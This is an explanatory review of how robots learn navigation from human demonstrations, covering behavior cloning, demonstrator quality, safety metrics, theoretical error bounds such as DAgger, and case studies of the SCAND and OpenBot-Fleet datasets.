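# Learning robot navigation from human demonstrations: how the choice of demonstrators and the quality of their data affect safety

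## How a robot learns to navigate from people, and how its safety is measured

In imitation learning, engineers program a robot by recording a person doing a task and fitting a model that copies what the person did, so they do not have to write rules for every situation. For mobile robots, such as those that carry supplies around hospitals and warehouses, the task is navigation, which means reaching a goal without hitting anything or anyone. The robot's later behavior depends on who drove it during the recording, how well they drove, and what they encountered.

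Selvaraj, Mitrevski and Houben (2025), in *Are Learning-Based Approaches Ready for Real-World Indoor Navigation?*, give a small but complete example of learning from demonstrations. The researchers set out obstacles in a university hallway and used a joystick to steer a wheeled robot around them, mostly at low speed, in 19 runs of about 3 m each. The robot recorded the operator's commands, camera images, its own position and speed, and readings from a laser scanner that measures distances in a flat plane. A neural network then learned to predict the operator's command from the laser scan and the position of the goal. After training, the network drove the robot.

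With the laser scanner alone, the robot completed five straight runs and five corridor turns without a collision. When a person walked across its path, it hit them in three runs out of five. A second network that also received camera images did better in tight spaces but hit the person all five times. A conventional planner, which treats the goal as an attracting force and obstacles as repelling ones, avoided the person. Selvaraj and colleagues suspect the collisions happened because the demonstrations contained only stationary obstacles. They also mention hardware delays, and they did not retrain the network on runs with moving people, so the cause remains uncertain. The laser network also took 90 seconds on average for a straight run that the planner finished in 65, which the researchers attribute to the operator's slow driving in the demonstrations.

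### From recordings to a policy

The *state* is the information the robot has when it chooses a move. In *CeDR-Nav* (2026), a navigation method for robots of different shapes and sizes, the state consists of the laser scan, the goal's position relative to the robot, and the robot's current speeds. The *action* is the motion command, which sets how fast the robot drives and turns. A *policy*, written π, is the learned rule that turns a state into an action. A *demonstration* is the recording of one run as a sequence of state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), and so on.

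*Behavior cloning* is the simplest way to get from demonstrations to a policy. It treats each recorded moment as an exercise with a known answer: given this state, predict what the demonstrator did. Selvaraj and colleagues trained their networks to minimize the mean squared error,

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

where N is the number of recorded moments, aᵢ is the demonstrator's command at moment i, and θ stands for the adjustable weights of the network. If the robot chooses from a short menu of commands, such as left, straight and right, the usual loss is −log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ), averaged over the data. It is small when the policy gives a high probability to whatever the demonstrator chose.

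Neither formula has a term for collisions, so an error of 0.1 m/s counts the same in an empty corridor as half a meter from a child. Common situations also outweigh rare ones. For *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) collected 11 hours of driving on a busy university campus. They sought out the minutes between classes when the paths filled up, but 73% of the demonstrations still showed the robot just following its planned path. They point out that a network trained on such data can reach a fairly low loss while ignoring pedestrians altogether.

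A low loss on recordings is weak evidence of good driving, partly because a small mistake takes the robot to places the demonstrator never visited, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites a test of six policies for handling objects in which low action error correlated only weakly with real-world success (r = 0.31), while success in a carefully matched simulator correlated strongly with it (r = 0.92). The test did not involve navigation among people, but the loss has the same form in navigation.

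Safety also depends on how the robot is trained. When Han and colleagues changed the network and the training procedure but kept the same recordings, simulated collisions fell from 0.06 to 0.01 per meter. A comparison of two groups of demonstrators therefore has to use the same network and training procedure for both, because otherwise a difference of that size could come from the training.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function, a numerical score that the demonstrator seems to be maximizing, and then trains a policy to maximize that score (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). Offline reinforcement learning needs recordings that already include rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for each collision, and learns which actions lead to higher total rewards without any further trial runs. It can learn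 from a bad run what to avoid, whereas behavior cloning would copy the run.

### Who the "expert" is

Researchers in this field call the source of the demonstrations the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define it as one or more "proficient agents," human or otherwise. This definition assumes proficiency, but researchers can use the word without testing for it, so it is safest to read "expert" as the name of a role in training. Four quite different sources fill that role.

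Often a person teleoperates the robot, as in the hallway. Operators can use their judgment about other people, but they may also react to things the robot cannot sense, such as a voice around the corner. Even with a human operator, the person may not do all the driving. In the campus recordings of Han and colleagues, a conventional controller drove by default and the operator took over when necessary, so the controller produced the 73% that is path-following.

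Other projects learn from pedestrians who never controlled a robot. *DeepMoTIon* (2018) starts from annotated videos of people walking through public places, replaces the walkers one at a time with a simulated robot, and estimates what a laser scanner on that robot would have measured. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) recovers walkers' actions from walking-tour footage. Such videos cheaply provide many examples of ordinary human behavior, but nobody in them is reacting to a robot. Han and colleagues encountered pedestrians who blocked their robot on purpose, and videos of people walking among other people contain no equivalent behavior.

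The expert can also be a program. In *LiCS* (2024), a local planner, an algorithm that computes the next short stretch of motion, steers a simulated robot through clutter while a network learns to copy its commands. A pedestrian model, a set of equations for how walkers avoid one another, can also serve as the expert. Programs are consistent and don't tire, but they too fail in some situations. The planner that avoided the walking person in the hallway steered into an obstacle outside the robot's field of view in the tight-space test, and a network that copied it would have learned the same mistake.

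Finally, one policy can learn from another. *X-Nav* (2025) trains expert policies in simulation by reinforcement learning (trial and error), then trains a single general policy on their demonstrations. The experts receive privileged information, including exact terrain heights and the robot's mass and dimensions. If the right action depends on something the learner cannot sense, the demonstrations will contain different actions for states that the learner cannot tell apart.

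These differences limit how far the findings of one kind of study apply to another. Researchers can cleanly test the effect of noise by adding random noise to a planner's commands. But tired or hurried people err in patterns, so random noise may be a poor model of their mistakes.

### How a demonstration can be poor

*Unsafe actions* are the most obvious defect. An operator in a hurry may steer the robot around a corner with a few centimeters to spare, or between two people who are talking. If the robot reaches its goal without incident, the recording enters the training set as a success. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that suboptimal experts can pass errors on to the learner, particularly in edge cases. Slowness is a milder fault because it makes a demonstration suboptimal but not dangerous, and a slow robot may well be safer.

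*Noisy commands* occur when a demonstrator's thumb twitches on the joystick or when they overcorrect in a narrow doorway. LiCS deliberately adds random noise to the commands that the simulated robot executes, but trains the network to copy the planner's original, noise-free commands. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the network learns how to respond when that happens. Noise in the commands the network learns to copy does not have this benefit.

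Operators can disagree even when each is driving well. Han and colleagues observe that a robot facing an oncoming pedestrian may turn left, turn right or wait. Suppose half the operators turn left at 0.5 radians per second and half turn right at the same rate. A model trained to minimize squared error would predict the average, which is zero, and the robot would drive straight at the person. Han and colleagues instead used a network that assigns separate probabilities to left, straight and right before it picks an exact speed, which brought a modest improvement.

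*Sensor and timing errors* create mismatches between what the robot saw and what the driver did. If the log records each command 0.2 seconds late, a robot moving at 1 m/s learns to brake 20 cm too late, however careful the driver was. Footage of pedestrians adds more uncertainty because the scans are reconstructions. DeepMoTIon builds them from annotated tracks and a hand-made map of fixed obstacles.

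*Missing situations* are harder to spot, because every recording in the set may be fine. The hallway data contained 432,516 sensor frames, but they all came from 19 short drives with nobody walking through. Selection can also create gaps. CeDR-Nav counts only successful episodes as demonstrations, which is sensible but removes every run that ended in failure. The internet-video project also pointed out that imitation data lack off-course states, failures and recoveries. It turned its footage into a simulator where a policy could make mistakes and practice, and starting that practice from an imitation policy brought no benefit.

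Some gaps in the data are easy to fill. Han and colleagues mirrored every recording left to right, so that counterclockwise loops also supplied clockwise ones, and found that this helped a lot. But mirroring can't supply a kind of recovery that nobody recorded, and it would also erase a local custom of passing on the right.

### Four ways to measure safety

The *collision rate* is the share of trials that end in a collision, but definitions vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) uses the same name for the average number of collisions per run, which can exceed one. It also lists separate counts for collisions with walls and with people. Other papers, including one by Han and colleagues, count collisions per meter. One collision per 100 m would be hard to notice in 3 m hallway runs but would mean about ten collisions on a 1 km delivery.

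Outdoors, a supervisor usually takes control before the robot touches anyone, so collisions are rare and a poor measure of safety. Researchers can instead report *interventions per 100 m*, which is the number of takeovers divided by the meters driven, times 100. For example, six takeovers in 1.5 km give 0.4. *Physical AI* recommends that papers state the denominator and report resets and assisted successes separately. The figure also depends on the supervisor, since a nervous one might take over when the robot is two meters from a person, while a relaxed one might wait until it is half a meter away.

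A robot can avoid every collision and still pass far too close to obstacles or people. The *share of time spent too close* measures this. *Principles and Guidelines* defines a version for people as the portion of a run in which the nearest person is within a set distance, often 0.5 m. It calls this "space compliance," a confusing name because a higher value is worse under that definition. The threshold needs to be stated, because half a meter is generous in a crowded elevator but alarmingly close on an empty plaza. A related measure, the minimum time to collision, also accounts for speed. It is based on how soon the robot and person would meet if both kept going straight.

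The last measure is *how safe bystanders say they felt*. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests asking "How safe was the robot's motion?" with answers from "Unsafe" to "Safe." Many at the symposium considered surveys the gold standard, though expensive and difficult to do well. It also matters who answers. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) collected five-point ratings of 24 laboratory runs, but the raters watched top-down animations, so they could judge speed and distance but not report how it felt to have the robot approach from behind.

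### Why small trials prove little

Suppose a robot completes n trials with no collisions. If its true collision rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the collision rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a collision | Upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
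| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

So a robot that completes ten trials without a collision could still hit something in about one trial in four. The five collision-free corridor turns in the hallway study are compatible with a collision rate as high as 45%. For larger n, the upper bound is close to 3/n. A similar rule works for distance if collisions occur independently along the way, so a kilometer without a collision is still compatible with a rate of about 0.3 per 100 m.

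Comparisons between policies need even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few robot experiments run close to that many. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the counts beside the percentages. In its example from a pancake task, the success rates of 83% and 65% came from 15 successes in 18 trials and 11 in 17, too few trials for the difference to be decisive.

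The assumption most likely to fail is that test runs are independent. Twenty runs in one hallway on one afternoon, with the same volunteer walking across, are closer to one repeated test than to twenty separate ones. Participants in the symposium behind *Principles and Guidelines* recalled several robots that had a good record around their developers and then collided with visitors. A postmortem found that the developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

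## What theory predicts when the demonstrator is imperfect

A few dozen test runs reveal little about rare collisions, so theorists assume a rate at which a policy fails to copy its demonstrator and calculate how much worse than the demonstrator it could drive. The answer depends on how long the robot drives and on what is wrong with the demonstrations.

### Why small copying errors compound

The *horizon* T is the number of steps in a run. For a robot that chooses a command ten times a second, a 20-second run has T = 200. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 could mean that the robot touched something. J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under the policy π, and J(π*) is the expected total cost under the expert, π*. The error rate ε is the share of steps in the expert's runs at which the policy would pick a different action from the expert.

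As long as the robot has copied every action, it is exactly where the expert would be, and its chance of a mistake at the next step is the same as on the recordings. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is therefore at most Tε. After the first mistake the robot may be somewhere that no recording covers. Nothing then limits what it does, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the two numbers gives the bound that Ross and Bagnell published in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010):

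J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If a run has T = 200 steps and the probability of a mistake at each step is ε = 0.0001, at most 2% of runs contain a mistake, but each mistake can spoil up to 200 steps. The average number of spoiled steps per run can therefore reach 200² × 0.0001 = 4. Doubling the length of the run quadruples this maximum.

Some problems come close to this worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a task in which the learner trains on correct previous outputs but later has to rely on its own outputs. For the same T and ε, the formula for that task gives about 2 expected mistakes. This is half of what the bound allows, but a hundred times the 0.02 expected if mistakes never led to further mistakes. Schapire (2010), in *A reduction from apprenticeship learning to classification*, obtained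 a bound proportional to √ε, so a hundredfold cut in errors guarantees only a tenfold improvement.

### DAgger and the cost of recovery

Behavior cloning measures ε on the expert's states, but the robot drives through its own. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that collects training data where the robot actually goes:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
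2. That policy drives. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken.
3. The engineers add these labeled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In early rounds, the expert can take some of the control, because the first policies make many mistakes and reach states that later policies never will.

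To see what this achieves, let the policy drive the first t steps of a run and the expert drive the rest. Now let the policy drive one step more. If it picks the expert's action at that step, nothing changes. If it picks another, the total cost rises by at most u, the extra cost of one wrong action when the expert drives from then on. Going from t = 0 to t = T takes T such changes, and a wrong action occurs at an average rate of ε, which now refers to the policy's own states. This gives

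J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

For the same 200 steps and error rate, the extra cost is 200 × 0.0001 × u = 0.02u. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant that does not grow with T, and it holds only after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. For 200 steps, that could mean hundreds of rounds of driving and labeling.

The recovery cost u depends on the place. In a wide corridor, a driver can undo a wrong turn within a few steps, so u might be 5 and the bound on the extra cost 0.1. At the top of a staircase, nobody can undo a wrong turn, so in the worst case u is as large as T and the bound is 4 again. The recovery cost also depends on the demonstrator, because the definition assumes the expert takes over after the mistake. An operator who drives well in normal conditions but panics near a wall has a large u.

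### The demonstrator's own collisions

Both bounds add the copying error to J(π*). Suppose an operator collides with something in 2 runs out of 100, and each collision adds 1 to that run's cost. Then J(π*) = 0.02. A policy that copies this operator perfectly has ε = 0 and also collides in 2 runs out of 100. More recordings of the same operator can reduce ε, but they don't change J(π*). Newer theory also bounds the policy's performance relative to the demonstrator's. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, emphasize that their expert can be any policy and need not be optimal.

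The theory cannot guarantee a cost below J(π*), though a robot may do better, for instance when training smooths out a driver's jitter. This limit depends on what counts as a cost. The bounds hold for any cost between 0 and 1, including ones the learner never sees, so a slow, careful operator can have a high J(π*) for travel time and a very low one for collisions.

### Random noise and systematic error

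Suppose the correct turn rate in some situation is 0.3 rad/s and the operator's thumb adds random jitter with a standard deviation of 0.2 rad/s. A network that minimizes squared error learns the average command for that situation. With n independent examples, the jitter averages out to an error of about 0.2/√n rad/s, which is 0.02 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 400, so halving the error takes four times the data.

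Foster and colleagues find a similar effect for whole runs. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the upper bound on the gap between policy and expert shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If the expert's actions vary at random, the bound shrinks only as 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times the data. How much this hurts depends on how much the random choices affect the outcome, so jitter that the driver corrects a moment later does little harm.

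Matching the driver that the operator would be *without* the noise can be much harder. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a demonstrator who takes the intended action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise takes one drawn from a noise distribution. Even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution, the data needed for behavior cloning can grow by a factor of about (1 − η)^−(T+2). For 200 steps this comes to:

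| Share of corrupted actions (η) | Data needed, relative to a clean demonstrator |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 8 times |
| 5% | about 32,000 times |

The factor is close to one divided by the probability that a run contains no corrupted actions. In the worst case, no method that learns only from the recordings can avoid this growth. If the learner drives and the same noisy expert labels the states it reaches, as in DAgger, the amount of data needed grows only as a power of T.

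Sriraman and colleagues tested this with language models on arithmetic and word problems. In the arithmetic task, with 20% corruption, behavior cloning learned nothing even after a million queries, while their interactive method reached perfect accuracy. But the corruption was severe, because every symbol after the first wrong one was also random. A driver whose thumb slips usually corrects it at once, so noisy driving is probably much less damaging than the corruption in this test.

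Systematic errors do not average out. If the operators also turn 0.05 rad/s too sharply at a certain corner, the typical error after n examples becomes √(0.2²/n + 0.05²). That is 0.054 rad/s after 100 examples and still 0.050 rad/s after 10,000. The validation recordings contain the same error, so the validation loss does not reveal it.

Sriraman and colleagues point out that when the noise is unknown, it may be impossible to work out what the clean expert would have done. Their guarantee for this case assumes that the clean expert is deterministic and that η(1 + ρ) is less than 1, where ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any single action. If the demonstrators always make the same mistake, ρ is 1, and the condition holds only if they make it less than half the time. A bad habit that most drivers share fails this condition, and the learner cannot distinguish it from skilled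 driving.

More data from the same source also does not help when the driver reacts to something the robot can't sense. None of the policies available to the robot then matches the driver, and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error misspecification error. Neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it.

### A mixture of styles

Good drivers who disagree cause a different problem. If they split evenly between +0.5 rad/s (left) and −0.5 rad/s (right) around an obstacle, the average squared error of a predicted turn rate a is

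½(a − 0.5)² + ½(a + 0.5)² = a² + 0.25

which is smallest at a = 0. Steering straight into the obstacle has a loss of 0.25, while a safe turn to either side has a loss of 0.5. Training therefore favors the one action that no driver took, and more data of the same kind only brings the prediction closer to zero.

An uneven split weakens the turn without canceling it. If 70% of the drivers go left, the average is 0.2 rad/s. At 0.5 m/s, two seconds of turning at that rate move the robot about 20 cm to the side, compared with 46 cm at the drivers' own rate. The smaller shift may not be enough to clear the obstacle. The problem is worst when the obstacle is close and straight ahead. Once the robot has drifted a little to the left, most of the demonstrations from there continue left, so the average turn is stronger.

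*Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar stall in reinforcement learning. An agent started midway between symmetric goals. It hardly moved when its policy could represent only a single bell curve of actions, because the opposite goals canceled out. With a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action, it set off toward different goals on different tries. Another solution is a mixture model, which combines several weighted bell curves. For the obstacle, such models can put half the probability on each turn and almost none on driving straight.

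A learned policy needs to represent many routes through a cluttered room. Five obstacles that the robot can pass on either side allow up to 2⁵ = 32 routes, and the obstacle courses in *From Noise to Control* (2026) have 24 and 32 distinct routes. The robot must also stick with the route it chooses. If it samples a new side ten times a second, the left and right movements can cancel out, just as they do when a policy averages the demonstrations.

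A balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a balanced policy either. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained ten diffusion policies to rotate a T-shaped object, which works equally well in both directions. Every training batch contained equal numbers of examples for each direction, yet each policy turned the object almost exclusively one way, and that direction could change with the random seed. In navigation, such a preference is harmless if both sides of an obstacle are free. But where people expect a robot to keep right, two robots trained on the same recordings could choose different sides.

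A more serious concern for safety is that a model that keeps good driving styles separate also preserves bad ones. If 5% of the drivers squeeze through between a person and a wall, a model that reproduces the data faithfully will do the same in about 5% of such encounters. A model that averages the demonstrations would only shift its command slightly because of those drivers. Representing several options solves the problem of conflicting good drivers, but it makes excluding careless ones more important.

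These models can also need a lot of computing power. *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy* (2026) compared several on a real robot in an obstacle-avoidance task, with 200 trials per model and a new command due ten times a second. The diffusion policy succeeded in about 45% of trials, and in 20% the robot never started moving. The task included grasping, so these rates do not apply to driving, but mobile robots also have limited onboard computing power. According to *MARS Policy* (2026), only some phases of a task call for several options, and plain regression learns more efficiently in the others. For a delivery robot, that would suggest using regression in an empty corridor and a richer model at the obstacle.

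### Missing recoveries

The error rate ε covers only states that the expert visited. If no demonstrator ever came within 30 cm of a wall, the policy's behavior there does not affect ε. An operator who always stays in the middle of the corridor never shows the robot how to get back to it, so excellent driving can leave a larger gap in the demonstration data than mediocre driving.

The first derivation counted up to 200 steps for each mistake because the robot might never recover. If the recordings teach it to recover within five steps, each mistake counts for at most about five, and the extra cost falls from 4 to 5 × 200 × 0.0001 = 0.1, even though the error rate on the expert's states is the same.

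Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that adding small random disturbances to the executed commands, as in LiCS, can spare the expert from labeling the robot's own mistakes round after round. The disturbances push the robot in the directions in which copying errors are most likely to grow. The proof assumes that the expert can recover from bounded disturbances. A demonstrator who wobbles may therefore still provide good data, provided that the recorded command at each moment is a sensible correction.

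### When the quadratic growth disappears

The T² in Ross and Bagnell's bound long counted as a basic weakness of behavior cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that under certain conditions it disappears. For a deterministic expert, with probability 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the expert's total reward by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. T does not appear. If only the outcome counts, such as whether the robot reached its goal, longer runs need no extra demonstrations. If every step can earn or lose up to 1, then R = T and the growth is linear.

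This argument starts from the chance that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in a run, rather than from errors per step as the older argument does. The two drive identically until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is driving, and the shift from the expert's states to the robot's no longer matters.

At an error rate of 0.0001 per step, the share of runs that contain an error can vary widely. The extra cost is at most 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02 if all the errors fall in one run out of 10,000, but it can reach 200 × 0.02 = 4 if they are spread over 2% of the runs, one in each. Training with the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | s), directly limits the share of runs that contain an error.

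The result depends on that loss, on a single network used at every step, and on a set of policies that contains the expert. Foster and colleagues met the last condition in their experiments by using a neural network as the expert and giving the learner the same architecture. The learner did no worse on longer runs with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. It did do worse on longer sequences when the task was to close brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex network.

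Human drivers are unlikely to meet these conditions. If the best available policy still differs from the expert at some rate, the loss from that mismatch can grow with T² again. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cautions that results here are hard to compare, because researchers measure error in incompatible ways and converting between them often adds factors of T. A pool of operators with different styles also amounts to a stochastic expert, one who may act differently in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that when every step can add to the loss, learning from such an expert can take on the order of T² demonstrations, even if the learner can ask the expert questions during training.

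### Commands on a continuous scale

All the bounds so far rely on the policy choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is reasonable when the only actions are left, straight and right. But a turn rate can take any value, so a network that outputs 0.499 when the driver chose 0.5 counts as making a mistake. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that with enough data a learner can make its squared error arbitrarily small and still almost never match the expert exactly. In that case ε is 1 and the bounds provide no guarantee.

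They also prove that copying errors can grow exponentially. Their main result assumes that the expert and the robot's physics are both smooth, and that the effects of any disturbance die out by themselves. Even so, on some systems of this kind, every smooth, deterministic policy suffers errors that grow at least as fast as 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. Over 200 steps, that is a factor of about 17,000. If the system is unstable without control, the factor is 2^T for any policy, and an error of 0.0001 reaches 1 within 14 steps, ignoring constants.

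The proof uses two systems that respond differently to commands but produce identical expert recordings. A smooth policy that copies those recordings must amplify errors on one of the two systems, and the recordings don't show which one it is driving. Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem because it learns from the same recordings. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, the policy's driving got worse during training while its validation loss improved, and random commands did better than any learned policy.

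These are deliberately constructed worst cases. A wheeled robot with a slight steering error drifts steadily off its line instead of doubling its drift at every step, so the error of a slow hospital cart is unlikely to grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavior cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, which is another reason to record more than just flawless runs.

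One can also change the policy to use *action chunking*, in which the network predicts a short sequence of commands and the robot executes them all before taking a new observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents exponential error growth if disturbances die out without feedback. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that chunks of k commands reduce a worst-case factor of 2^T over T steps to about (k + 1)^(T/k). For 40 steps and chunks of eight, the factor falls from about a trillion to 59,049. A policy that acts on an old observation gets the same reduction.

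At ten commands a second and 1 m/s, a robot that executes commands in chunks of eight can travel 80 cm before it responds to someone stepping out of a doorway. The proofs don't cover this risk because they count only copying errors and don't model pedestrians.

Engineers can also round commands to a fixed set of values, so that the logarithmic loss applies again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyzes how to limit the rounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can also compound exponentially.

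### Average cost and rare accidents

Nearly all of these results limit only the average cost. An extra cost of 0.02 steps per run could mean that the robot brushes a wall for one step in every fiftieth run, or that it drives perfectly in 9,999 runs and loses control for all 200 steps of the next. Because the cost of a step cannot exceed 1, scraping a door frame can also count as much as injuring a child.

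Rare situations barely affect the error rate ε. If a child steps out in one of every 20,000 recorded moments, a policy that does the wrong thing whenever this happens adds only 0.00005 to ε, so it can still meet the target of 0.0001 used above.

The proofs have the same limit. Zhang and colleagues cap the error at 1 per step so that rare runs in which the robot goes completely astray do not dominate the total. Simchowitz and colleagues note that errors confined to rare events hardly change any bounded average. For a broader class of randomized policies, the exponential growth they prove occurs only in very rare runs, which have little effect on the average but may be the ones in which someone is hurt.

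If every collision has a cost of at least 1, the share of runs with a collision is at most the average cost per run, J(π). To guarantee that copying adds no more than one collision per 10,000 runs of 200 steps, the formula with u = 1 requires an error rate of at most 0.0001/200, or 5 in 10 million. By the 3/n rule for clean records, confirming such a rate takes six million independent moments without a copying error, and successive moments of the same drive are far from independent.

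Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, directly bounds the chance of a large deviation for robots whose motors follow position commands through a feedback loop. The bound multiplies a term based on the validation loss by an amplification factor that depends on the loop's settings. It is tightest for soft, heavily damped settings and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones, so the same policy with the same loss may be safer on one robot than on another. The proof assumes that errors at different moments are independent and that extreme errors are very rare. A habit copied from a driver violates the first assumption, because the robot repeats the same error every time it reaches the same corner.

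## How published projects chose, instructed and checked their demonstrators

Theorists can assume an expert with expected cost J(π*) in a proof, but researchers who record real driving have to find drivers, instruct them and decide which runs to keep. Most papers cover this in a few paragraphs. To compare projects, it helps to ask who drove in each one, why the researchers treated those people as experts, what instructions they received, and which recordings the researchers threw away.

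### Four drivers on a campus in Texas

*Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) contains recordings of people steering robots through crowds at the University of Texas at Austin. The 138 runs total 8.7 hours and 25 miles (40 km). Four people drove, including Karnan and Nair. They used a joystick to steer a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot and a wheeled Clearpath Jackal along sidewalks and roads, across lawns and through buildings. They went out when foot traffic was heaviest, and drove near the stadium on two football game days.

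The driver always walked about two meters behind the robot. From there, a driver may react to things the robot cannot sense. Pedestrians could also see that someone was controlling the robot. Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, point out that nobody knows how much an operator walking behind a robot changes people's reactions to it.

Karnan and colleagues labeled each run in SCAND with the social situations that occurred. The labels include 74 instances of moving with the flow of pedestrians and 34 of crossing a street, but only six each of blind corners and cutting through a line of waiting people. A policy trained on SCAND therefore has few examples of meeting someone at a blind corner, regardless of how well the four demonstrators drove.

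The paper describes the demonstrations as socially compliant, meaning that the robot adjusts its path to account for other people's goals. It mentions no driving test, outside review of the recordings or rule for discarding bad runs, so the main evidence that the drivers were experts is that the researchers chose them.

Karnan and colleagues checked whether their drivers differed. They took 16 runs that two drivers had made along the same campus road, trained a neural network on 12 and held back four. The network received ten seconds of laser scans, motion data and joystick commands, along with the path the driver took next, and had to identify the driver. It was right 74.48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that there is more than one socially compliant way to drive in the same place.

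That conclusion depends on both drivers having been compliant. The network could have told them apart just as easily if one had habitually cut people off. The test was also small. All the ten-second samples from one run share the same crowd and weather, so the network may partly have learned to recognize the run instead of the driver's style. Still, if the two did drive differently, a policy that averages their commands could have the problem of conflicting turns even with only two drivers.

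The researchers then trained a policy by behavior cloning on the recordings from Spot. The policy also received a route from *move_base*, a widely used conventional planner. They compared paths by Hausdorff distance, which is roughly the widest gap between two paths. On runs held back from training, the average distance from the driver's path was 1.25 for the planner's route and 0.26 for the learned one. The network therefore copied the drivers well, but this comparison doesn't measure how well the drivers themselves drove.

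For that, the researchers turned to 14 participants, who met Spot indoors. In one scenario the participant stood still in the robot's path. In the other, participant and robot started ten meters apart and walked to each other's starting points. Each participant experienced both the learned policy and move_base, in random order, and rated them from 1 to 5:

| Question | Policy trained on SCAND: mean (standard deviation) | move_base: mean (standard deviation) |
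|---|---|---|
| How safe did you feel around the robot? | 4.71 (0.70) | 2.89 (1.18) |
| How socially compliant was the robot? | 4.39 (0.99) | 2.86 (0.82) |

The difference is large, and the researchers found it statistically significant, although their test appears to treat two ratings from the same person as ratings from two people. It is less clear how much the choice of drivers contributed. Karnan and colleagues acknowledge that move_base was not designed to behave socially, so a policy trained on four other people might have beaten it too. The participants also met the robot one at a time, with no crowd or blind corner, and the paper does not report how many collisions or near misses occurred.

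Karnan's later dissertation, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), reports a study in which participants generally preferred a hybrid of a conventional planner and a behavior-cloned policy to either one by itself. This weakens the case for relying on imitation alone.

Karnan and colleagues also warn that their data may contain regional habits, such as keeping to the right and overtaking pedestrians on the left, because they recorded in only one city.

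### Written instructions for 72 crowd workers

For *OpenBot-Fleet*, Müller, Brahmbhatt and colleagues (2024) recruited far more people and knew much less about them. They sent small wheeled robots costing about $100 each to 72 crowd workers, who attached their own smartphones as camera and computer. The workers drove the robots around their homes with a game controller and produced 15,642 recordings with more than a million images.

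Because so many strangers were driving, the researchers relied on instructions. Workers had to put the robot on the floor before recording, take the shortest path to the goal, steer around furniture and other obstacles, and drive smoothly without stopping, circling or zigzagging. They could end a run early only if the robot had collided. They had to choose a new start and goal at least every five to ten runs. For privacy, they had to avoid recording faces and review each recording before submitting it. An automatic check made sure that each run covered at least two meters and that nobody picked the robot up partway through.

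These rules suited a robot learning to get around a living room, but some would be risky for a robot among people. The shortest path around a table passes close to its corner, and a driver who is not allowed to stop cannot show the robot how to wait for someone in a doorway. Because the workers also had to keep faces out of view, their recordings probably contain few encounters with people.

Müller and colleagues report that data quality still varied with the workers' experience and motivation. Before training a behavior-cloning policy, they removed bad recordings and all frames without a control signal, such as when the robot was standing still. This cut the training set by 38%, from 957,434 frames to 590,465. They do not define a bad recording in the main text.

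In 40 trials in four unfamiliar environments, the resulting policy reached the goal once and collided 38 times. The researchers offer several explanations: behavior cloning is sensitive to bad samples, not all of the workers were experts, and the workers may have had different driving styles or cared more about finishing the task than about driving well.

Their own system used the images in the workers' recordings to learn where the floor ends, but ignored the workers' commands. A controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation steered the robot. The system collided in 14 of 40 trials, and in 6 of 40 after up to 200 practice runs in each environment.

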